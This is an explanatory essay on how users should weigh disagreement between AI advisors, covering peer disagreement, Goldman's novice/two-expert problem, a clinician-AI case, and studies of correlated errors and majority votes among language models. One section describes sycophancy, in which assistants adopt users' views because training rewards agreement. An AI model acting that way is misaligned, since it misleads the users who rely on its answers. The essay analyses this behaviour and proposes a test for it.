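The home buyer from the earlier example is 90% confident that the fee is worth paying, and an assistant then disagrees. The $4,000 fee saves $80 a month, so it pays for itself after 50 months, ignoring interest. The buyer's confidence rests on that calculation and on a forecast of how long they will keep the loan.

On the right-reasons view, the buyer should stay at 0.9 if the evidence supports it. They can only act on this by rechecking, which is a good idea anyway. On the total evidence view, they should lower their confidence somewhat even if 0.9 was right, and lower it more if several independent advisors also say no. Private insight is a weak reason to hold firm here, because the buyer can easily tell the assistant most of what only they know, such as a plan to move in three years. Self-trust might justify a small bias toward the buyer's own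 answer. Permissivism doesn't apply to the division, but two sensible advisors could well differ a little about the chance that the buyer will still have the loan after 50 months.

Lackey's view gives the most usable advice. If the assistant claims that the fee pays for itself in 20 months, the buyer can dismiss the claim, because 20 payments of $80 come to only $1,600. If the assistant instead disputes the forecast, the buyer has much less reason to stand firm and should change their view considerably.

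All of this assumes that the assistant is roughly your peer. The philosopher Nathan King argues that strict peers, with the same evidence and equal ability to assess it, hardly exist in practice. He would rather ask what you should do when you have no reason to think you are better placed than the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to judging who weighs more. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you may as well treat their weights as equal.

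Often, though, you can tell which party is better placed, and Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* gives the standard view that belief should then follow that party. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and your errors are unrelated to the system's. If you are right 80% of the time on such questions and the system 99%, then when you disagree, you have only about a 4% chance of being right. If you are right 95% of the time and the system 60%, your chance is about 93%. However carefully you reasoned, it would be a mistake to stand firm in the first case or move halfway in the second.

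It is hard to know which case you are in. Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, asks people to assess their reasons for considering the other party a peer. The diners had years of checked bills as evidence, while a user may have only a few conversations with an AI advisor, perhaps about other subjects.

### Doctors and medical AI

Doctors already face this problem. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss an invented case of a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding and a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr Parker, prefers no drugs and close monitoring. Hospitals have used the system for over five years, and its recommendations are about as good as those of human clinicians, so on its record it counts as a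 peer.

Even so, the doctor and the system have different evidence. The system has compared the patient with many similar patients, while Dr Parker has seen that this one is stable and has heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. They may also weigh the risks differently, since one recommendation guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. Medical guidelines don't establish which treatment is better here, so permissivism is much more plausible than it was for the restaurant bill. It is less plausible for whether a scan shows a clot, because that question has one right answer.

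Pozzi and colleagues reject any fixed rule for such cases, whether to defer to the system, overrule it, or ask a second doctor. They think people often exaggerate how well medical AI performs. That criticism relies on a 2024 article, and AI has improved a great deal since, but their point about different evidence would hold even for a very accurate system. Overruling the system can also be dangerous. They cite a rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after a human overrode a computerised safety system. A second doctor takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and might recommend yet another treatment. Asking for one only when doctor and system disagree also misses cases where both make the same mistake. The paper contains no data on patients, so it can't show which approach works best.

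The paper suggests that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Conciliationism alone doesn't justify this compromise, because conciliationists split the difference between credences, not treatments. Two diners who calculated $43 and $45 have no reason to believe the answer is $44, and a short course is a good idea only if it is good for this patient. Dr Parker may have a credence of 0.5 in each treatment being best but still has to choose one, because waiting leaves the patient untreated.

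## How a non-expert can choose between experts who disagree

Unlike the diners, the mathematician and Dr Parker, most people who ask two AI assistants a question have no answer of their own to defend. Suppose a homeowner finds a diagonal crack in a wall and shows a photo of it to two assistants. One says that old houses settle and a little filler will do. The other says that the foundation is probably moving and a structural engineer should look at it soon. The homeowner knows nothing about foundations, and both assistants seem to know a great deal.

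Conciliationists and their critics disagree about how far you should move from your own answer, so their debate is little help to someone who doesn't have one. When two equally reliable advisors contradict each other, their answers give no reason to prefer either one, so the homeowner can make progress only by finding out whether one advisor is more reliable.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the *novice/two-expert problem*. The novice either has no opinions about the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them to judge the experts. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates already wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Others, including Tyler Burge, hold that you may accept what people tell you unless you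 have a reason not to, but a novice can't accept both experts' claims when they contradict each other.

Goldman is more hopeful than Hardwig. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people whose expertise is intellectual, and he lists five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
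- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who assess experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Following an argument and judging who argues better

An argument can help a novice in two ways. In what Goldman calls *direct* justification, the novice sees that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. This is often impossible because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't check them. In *indirect* justification, the novice judges the expert making the argument. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never offers a rebuttal. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the first expert's superior knowledge would explain why only one of them offers any. Goldman also gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies, though he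 warns that well-coached witnesses give them too.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks indirect justification, which judges experts by how they perform in debate, mostly rewards rhetoric. A well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who doesn't debate well. Counting only the good rebuttals doesn't solve this because, as Grundmann points out in *Experts*, a novice who could recognise them would already be something of an expert.

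With AI advisors, indirect justification is nearly useless. The homeowner can paste each assistant's answer into the other's window and ask for a rebuttal, and will nearly always get a well-written one within seconds. Neither assistant runs out of replies, so the one-sided pattern Goldman has in mind hardly ever appears. If one assistant does back down, it may only be because it backs down whenever anyone challenges it.

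Direct justification works better, sometimes better than with human experts, because an assistant will explain each step for as long as the user has patience. Suppose the second assistant says that cracks from a moving foundation tend to be wider at one end and that nearby doors often start to stick. The homeowner can measure the crack, try the doors, and check both claims against a surveyors' guide.

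### Test scores as credentials

Agreement from other experts counts only to the extent that they reached their views separately, which is doubtful for AI models trained on much the same text. Appraisals by independent testers are more promising. Testers put the same questions to many models and publish the scores, often by subject, and a user can find these in a few minutes. Human credentials, as Grundmann notes, mainly reflect past expertise. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a renowned virologist before he came to deny that a virus causes AIDS. Test scores can be more current, because testers can examine the version of a model that people are using now.

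A small lead in test scores is only a slight reason to prefer one model's answer. Suppose one model scores 90% on yes-or-no questions and another scores 88%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the leader is right only 55% of the time. If the second model scores 80% instead, that figure rises to 69%. The most useful figure would be how often each model was right on the questions where the two differed, but testers seldom publish it. The test questions may also be unlike the user's. A high score on engineering exams, for example, is weak evidence of skill at judging a wall from a photograph. A developer may also have prepared its model for a well-known test.

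Levy objects that a novice who relies on appraisals of the experts faces the same kind of problem again, because the novice now has to choose between assessors. In long-running disputes, both sides can also include people with impressive credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science.

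Grundmann proposes trusting science as an institution, as long as it seems to be working properly, and then following the view that most scientists in the field share. A user can apply this to two AI advisors by checking their answers against the published guidance of the relevant profession. If only one answer departs from that guidance, the user has a good reason to prefer the other. This doesn't help when the guidance doesn't cover the question or the answer depends on the details of one house.

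### Incentives and the tendency to agree

A novice can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that funding distorted the conclusions, because companies may have chosen to fund research on the more promising drugs. Even so, a reader learns little from a favourable or neutral conclusion in a company-funded report, because 95% of those reports reach one.

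A model doesn't earn a salary, but the company that trains it has to make money and decides what the training rewards. This casts doubt on the suggestion in Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that AI advisors may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressures. If an assistant's developer took a commission from builders, the homeowner should be as suspicious of the assistant's advice to call in a builder as of the same advice from a builder. Users can usually find out how a developer makes its money, but not whether this affected a particular answer. When both developers sell similar subscriptions to similar customers, comparing their incentives won't help the user choose between the assistants.

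Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole field is more serious, because novices have trouble seeing it. For language models, an obvious candidate is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) mentions sycophancy among the features that affect when people are justified in relying on what AI systems tell them.

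Sycophancy makes an assistant's agreement much less informative than its disagreement. For example, an assistant might be right 80% of the time when the question is neutral but, when users reveal what they think, adopt their view in half (an invented figure) of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It would then agree with 90% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong. The likelihood ratio of its agreement would fall from 4 to 1.5, while that of its disagreement would stay at one quarter.

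Two assistants may therefore conflict only because the user worded the question differently. If the homeowner asks one "This is just settling, isn't it?" and the other "Should I be worried about this?", the answers may reflect the homeowner's mood. It is better to ask both the same neutral question in fresh conversations. The user can also test an assistant for sycophancy by asking it twice, in separate conversations, and hinting at a different answer each time. If it goes along with both hints, the user can't rely on either answer. This test is much harder to run on human experts, because they would remember the first conversation.

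### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers without being an expert, because a statement that only experts can assess now (an *esoteric* one) can later become one that anyone can check (an *exoteric* one). Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, you can't tell in advance which repair will fix your air conditioner, but you can tell afterwards whether it runs. Someone who is often right about such things is unlikely to be guessing, especially when there were thousands of possible answers.

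The homeowner will also eventually be able to check the answer without expertise. If the crack is much wider in six months, the first assistant was wrong. But the homeowner has to decide before then, and so needs the assistants' record on earlier questions.

In some fields, experts have hardly any track record to check. Grundmann thinks the method suits astronomy, physics and chemistry, but not history, politics or philosophy, which don't make predictions of this kind. Even visible results may not show what the novice needs to know. Levy points out that if your new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. He also says a novice can see that ChatGPT works, since a broken chatbot produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But this only shows that the software is running, and its advice about a foundation can be wrong and still look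 right until the wall moves.

A short track record mostly reflects luck. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and a user checks five answers from each. The worse assistant will do at least as well as the better one about half the time. With 50 answers from each, this happens about 10% of the time.

Huang's *Track Records* shows that early luck can mislead a whole community. In her simulation, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and predicts the next toss, and everyone can see how accurate everyone's predictions have been. In one version, the scientists form their opinions from their own tosses alone. In the other, most of them also give some weight to the opinions of colleagues with the best records. Opinions in the second version were less accurate on average, and having many followers was a much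 poorer sign of accuracy. A few scientists had good records early on through luck, and their mistakes spread. Everyone's opinions were then so similar that the records were little help in telling them apart. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone.

Huang models scientists who learn from one another, and she notes that a similar model by other researchers gave more optimistic results. Still, her model is a reason not to choose an assistant because it gave you or your friends a few impressive early answers.

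AI advisors raise two further problems. First, a record on one topic may not transfer to another, as Magnus found with ChatGPT on two neighbouring topics in philosophy. If an assistant has fixed your spreadsheet twenty times, that is little evidence that its advice about walls is good. Second, the record belongs to a particular version of the model, which the developer can replace without changing the product's name. Goldman allows novices to infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent too, and a user can reasonably make a similar inference about a new version from the same developer. This is weaker evidence than a record, so it makes sense to repeat a few old questions after an update.

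### The case for giving up on the problem

Levy concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/two-expert problem. He compares the novice to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who judges a question in someone else's field. For instance, an expert on the evolution of viruses usually can't say whether lockdowns did more good than harm. A novice also has to judge how an unfamiliar field works when deciding whether a scientific consensus formed in a healthy way or whose funding is more corrupting, and the novice knows even less than the trespasser. Watson (2025) likewise argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

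Levy thinks people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, though he doesn't deny that the criteria are the right ones. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the climate scientists who work there, and someone who trusts a group that rejects mainstream climate science will trust the experts it recommends. Both may check credentials, but the second person goes wrong by starting from bad sources, and more careful checking wouldn't fix that.

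This argument is strong for public controversies, where skilled campaigners may be working to make the bad experts look good, but much weaker for the crack in the wall. Levy says that if a track record could settle a persistent dispute, people would usually have used it already. But a conflict between two assistants may be only minutes old, and nobody has tried to settle it yet. Levy also accepts that track records can help people choose between mechanics, and most questions people ask AI assistants are probably more like car repairs than climate policy.

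He proposes making signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability more closely. When cities grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, trade associations and government rules partly replaced reputation. Testers who are financially independent of AI developers could play a similar role.

### Authorities or advisors

So far the aim has been to pick the better expert and believe what that expert says. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed an influential view on which people should treat experts in general this way. An expert is an *authority*, whose word replaces your own reasons for and against a claim. The main argument for this view is that if a doctor is right more often than you are, overruling the doctor whenever your own reasons seem strong enough will make you wrong more often. Zagzebski compares this to experiments in which people and rats try to predict a light that flashes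 green 75% of the time and red otherwise. The rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green 75% of the time and so are right only 62.5% of the time.

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey objects that this view gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. If each authority's word replaces all your other reasons, you have no reasons left for choosing between them. You can't believe both, and it would be strange to ignore both if one is much better supported. Lackey also thinks the argument from accuracy fails. You could do as well as the rats without discarding your own reasons, by giving the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. You could do even better by following the expert except when you know the expert is wrong.

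Lackey would treat experts as *advisors*, who owe you reasons and whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else. In one of her examples, an oncologist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague told her, without mentioning the test results. The diagnosis is right, but Matilda has done something wrong, because she couldn't answer any questions about it.

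An AI assistant will answer questions all day, but it can produce reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so asking for reasons helps only if the user checks some of them. Lackey also suggests that a novice who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded. This is poor advice for choosing between AI systems, because they can all easily produce clear explanations, and a sycophantic model will seem like a very good listener.

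### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Lange applies this debate directly to AI. He argues that some AI systems could count as *epistemic authorities*, meaning roughly sources that are in a much better position than you to find the truth in some field and able to help you find it. But he rejects the idea that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons. A user can't easily see how such a system reached its answer, and a record of success may lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know. On his view, users should defer to a proven system by default, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

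- the question is outside the field in which people have tested the system
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider

The third condition covers the homeowner's case. It is a sensible rule for when to stop deferring, but it doesn't settle what the homeowner should believe instead. To apply it, the homeowner also has to know whether the two assistants are comparably reliable, which is Goldman's problem again. Lange also thinks that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, and that specialised tools for reading medical images are among the closest.

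Others reject the comparison with human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, because expertise requires a kind of understanding they lack. Grundmann's account of human experts suggests a reply. The mathematician Ramanujan found correct solutions to very hard problems without being able to prove them, and Grundmann counts him as an expert whom other people should have believed. If Grundmann is right, understanding isn't necessary for expertise, let alone for deserving trust.

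Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes that human experts and AI systems are "black boxes" in the same sense. Some philosophers infer that both deserve the same blind trust because laypeople can't follow a human expert's reasoning or see inside an AI system. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that comparing the two was never meant to prove that AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. They add that AI may be a new kind of thing, both a scientific instrument and an expert.

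Bell proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers wherever the similarities are relevant. This avoids having to settle what AI systems are. Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. On Bell's approach, choosing between two AI systems is nearly the same problem as Goldman's, and his five sources are a natural place to start. But the approach is less reliable where AI systems differ from human witnesses. An AI system can change overnight while keeping the same name, and it can give each listener a different answer without remembering the last one.

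The homeowner can act without knowing which assistant is right about the crack. People test instruments on known cases, such as by putting two thermometers in ice water, and they ask experts for reasons. The homeowner can do both with language models, by showing the two assistants photographs of cracks that a surveyor has already diagnosed and by asking each one what signs to expect if its diagnosis of this crack were wrong.

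## How much a second AI opinion is worth when models share errors

Suppose the homeowner with the cracked wall shows the photo to three more assistants, and all three say the house is only settling. The count is now four to one against calling an engineer. Whether this should reassure the homeowner depends on why the four agree.

Goldman lists agreement from other experts as one of five sources of evidence, but warns against just counting how many agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their opinions add no evidence to the guru's own. Nor is a rumour better supported because you heard it from four people who all got it from one source. By Bayes' rule, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls an expert who fails this test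 a *non-discriminating reflector*. Even an expert who agrees with the first only 80% of the time adds nothing by agreeing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions are worthless as a rule and gives a qualified defence of counting experts. In a case from Lackey that supports a similar view, a student copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam, but only after considering whether the classmate is good at logic. The copied answer then seems to provide some evidence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies that only the student's good opinion of the classmate provides evidence. That opinion would have been just as informative if the student had missed the exam and copied nothing.

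Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted the agreement in advance. In his example, one person tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of others tell it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. The millions count as one opinion because they were bound to agree, even if they never met or copied anyone.

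Language models are more like the chicken-sexers than the guru's followers. They usually answer without seeing one another's replies, but their developers train them on much the same text, so they may make the same mistake for the same reason. But they don't always agree, so the homeowner needs a way to measure partial dependence.

### From error correlation to false agreement

*Error correlation* is the degree to which two advisors are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if one being wrong makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. It differs from how often they agree, since two excellent advisors agree almost all the time because both are right.

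*False agreement* happens when two advisors accept the same false claim. On a yes-or-no question, this is what happens whenever both are wrong. To calculate how often, write 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An advisor with error rate *p* then has an average score of *p* and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The covariance between two advisors' scores is the rate at which both are wrong minus *p*₁*p*₂, the rate that unrelated errors would produce. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, *r*. Rearranged, this becomes:

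false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. The first term depends only on the advisors' error rates, and the second depends on the tendency of their errors to coincide.

If one advisor is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, another is wrong on 20%, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 2% of questions. The better advisor alone is wrong on 8%, the worse one alone on 18%, and both are right on the remaining 72%. They disagree on 26% of questions, and the better advisor is right in 69% of those disagreements (18 of 26). When they agree, they are right 97% of the time (72 of 74).

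With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6 percentage points, and false agreement rises from 2% to 8%. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | They conflict | Better advisor right in a conflict | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 20% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 14% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.67 (the maximum here) | 10% | 10% | 100% | 89% |

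When two advisors share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and a conflict favours the better advisor more strongly. At an error correlation of 0.5, the second advisor's agreement raises the user's confidence in the better one from 90% to only 91%, because the second advisor agrees almost as often when the better one is wrong (80% of the time) as when it is right (87%). At a correlation of about 0.56, those two rates are equal and agreement adds no information. Above that, agreement slightly lowers confidence in the better advisor, because nearly all of its mistakes fall on questions where the two agree.

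When two equally reliable advisors disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, however correlated their errors are. But their agreement is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If each advisor is wrong 20% of the time, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time if their errors are uncorrelated, but 86% of the time if the correlation is 0.5.

If these error rates are all the user has to go on, they should not switch to the worse advisor's answer in any of the rows. But the second opinion can help them decide when to check further.

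### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would have matched a third of the time. On average, they matched 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks.

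Random picking is an easy baseline for shared errors to exceed, since some wrong options are much more tempting than others, to people as well as models. That matters for explaining the errors, but a user who gets the same wrong answer from two models is misled whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. More surprisingly, more accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for the company, so the mistakes that remain as models improve are more alike.

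Newer models show a similar pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, each with four options. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were unfair, because they relied on a document the models didn't have or on very recent court rulings, and one contained a misprint. But there were only five questions that all 15 models missed, so faulty questions can't explain most of the overlap.

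Asking the same model again is an even weaker check than asking a different one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy, which were wrong on 14% to 26% of questions. If two advisors are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, the formula gives an 82% chance that an answer they agree on is right when the correlation is 0.80, and an 87% chance when it is 0.42. Compared with the 80% accuracy of one advisor alone, agreement from a rerun therefore raises the user's confidence by two percentage points, and agreement from a different model raises it by seven.

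A model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected by running each question 50 times. The questions came from a mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. About three-quarters of the time, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a science question in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Consistency was a better guide for a smaller model that wrote out its reasoning first, but 28% of its consistent answers were still wrong.

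These models are old, and current ones make far fewer errors on such questions. The result still shows a limit to the advice to repeat a question in fresh conversations. Repetition reveals answers that vary at random, such as the three-to-two split in the mortgage example, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Ding then checked whether models from another company would have caught GPT-4.1's errors. On 46 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they picked the same wrong option. Given how often each model picked each letter, chance would have produced about five matches. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 picked the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, too few to rule out chance. The samples are small, but the results fit the much larger leaderboard data.

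### What a vote among many models is worth

A user who wants more than two opinions might ask nine models and take the most popular answer. The case for this goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each right more often than not and their errors are unrelated, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far real models fall short of this. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent voters who would carry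 as much information. For *k* voters it is:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For nine models, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Five models give nearly two, and no number of models with the same correlation would reach 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar test sets, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best model. Rewording the question changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

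Some of the models' shared "errors" may not be errors, because the human majority isn't always right about an ambiguous sentence. This probably explains part of the result but not most of it. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the human readers agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task with fixed answers, choosing the better of two replies, they were worth 2.0.

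Results were similar on the Colombian law questions. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, against 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so voting often missed a right answer that some model had given. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help and that users should look for better models, or for models that consult legal sources.

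That conclusion is a little too strong. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, so the vote beat a model picked at random by nearly ten points, and only four models beat the vote. Someone who knows which model is best on Colombian law should ask that one, but the researchers could identify it only because they had the answer key. For a user who doesn't know which model is best, a vote is a reasonable hedge. It is still much less accurate than Condorcet's theorem suggests, since fifteen models with that average accuracy and unrelated errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

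A majority vote can score lower than the group's best model, partly because models share errors and partly because weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote scored, on average, 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one. Variety did help among models of similar accuracy. On one test, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, but on another the gain was too small to be sure of.

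With three or more advisors, knowing how each pair's errors are correlated isn't enough to predict how often a majority vote will be wrong. Suppose three advisors answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong on 20, and each pair is wrong together on 10, which makes every correlation 0.375. If all three are wrong on the same 10 questions and each makes 10 more mistakes alone, the majority is wrong on 10 questions. But if the three are never all wrong on the same question, and each pair shares a different set of 10 errors, the majority is wrong on 30, which is more than any single advisor.

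Chen therefore recommends measuring directly how often all the models in a group get the same question wrong. No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on those questions. Across 67 models and 330 mathematics problems, all the models were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. This is more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, although the figure rests on only 17 problems.

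Question format greatly affects how often all the models fail together. On each question in the usual multiple-choice version of GPQA Diamond, at least one model was right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of 79 questions. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually land on the right letter. People rarely give their assistants four options, so the multiple-choice results in this section probably understate how often a group of models fails together in everyday use.

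More careful ways of counting votes can help somewhat. Many standard methods estimate how reliable each voter is but assume that voters' errors are unrelated once you know the right answer. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that such methods can choose the less probable answer even when their error rate for every voter is correct. A method that also models the dependence between errors did better on three real datasets. Someone comparing answers from a few assistants doesn't have the data to fit such a model. A crude substitute is to count assistants that tend to give the same answers as one voter.

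### Why a different developer helps only a little

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to consult models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, with sizes from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared pairs of models on the same true and false claims from five datasets, using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, instead of the models' written answers.

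With one type of probe, choosing the second model from a different family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why so little changed. If both models accept 20% of false claims, which is close to the average in the study, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 9.8%. Independent errors would still produce 4 points of that. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces only the other 5.8 points and brings the total to 8.2%. If the unfamiliar model is also a little worse, with an error rate of 25%, the total is 9.5%, which removes most of the gain. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing two models with error rates of 15% would reduce false agreement to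 6.8%.

A model's developer is also a poor guide to which models make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each developer left seven models worth slightly fewer effective votes than the original nine, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

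These effects may differ in size for current assistants, because Gorbett and colleagues studied models whose weights anyone can download and turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it. The arithmetic still applies to any pair of advisors. Accuracy on the subject should come first when choosing a second assistant. If two candidates are about equally accurate, it is sensible to pick one from a different developer than the first assistant's.

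### Disagreement as a warning of error

Disagreement between two advisors is firmer evidence than agreement, because at least one must be wrong if they contradict each other on the same factual question, while they may both be wrong even when they agree.

Kohli's panel shows how useful this can be. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, where at least one model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so it was wrong about four times as often. But the unanimous answers were less reliable than they looked. Nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer, while these models were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they were unanimous.

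A second model can help detect wrong answers without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which the second model reads the first model's answer. Software then uses the second model's next-token probabilities to calculate how improbable the second model rates the answer, or how uncertain its predictions are as it reads. Greater improbability or uncertainty suggests that the answer is more likely to be wrong. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, these measures identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. They are most valuable for confident errors, which the first model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal.

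Ordinary users can't see these probabilities, but they can run a rougher version of the same test by asking a second assistant. This is usually more useful than asking the first assistant a fifth time.

How many errors a conflict exposes again depends on how correlated the advisors' errors are. In the example with error rates of 10% and 20%, conflicts expose 80% of the better advisor's mistakes if errors are unrelated, but only 20% if the correlation is 0.5. A conflict is also weaker evidence that the better advisor is wrong when errors are correlated. That advisor is wrong in 31% of conflicts if errors are unrelated, but in only 14% if the correlation is 0.5, not much above its usual 10%. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, a second model exposed about 40% of the better model's errors, averaged over all pairs, so a user who checked answers only when two models conflicted would have missed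 the other 60%.

A user can find some shared errors by also asking about the opposite claim. For example, a home buyer could ask two assistants, in separate conversations, whether paying $4,000 to save $80 a month leaves them better off after five years, and then whether it leaves them worse off. An assistant that says yes to both questions has contradicted itself. If both assistants do this, they must share an error, and the buyer can tell this without knowing the right answer.

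Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a model that rejects the true version of a claim and accepts the false one is still consistent. The test can't distinguish two models that both do this from two that are right. Gorbett and colleagues found that the models' written answers were often inconsistent, which the test catches, partly because the models were too ready to say yes. The probes had been trained on both versions of each claim, and more of their shared errors were consistent, so the test missed them. Better-trained assistants are likely to do the same, so the test will probably catch less as models become more consistent.

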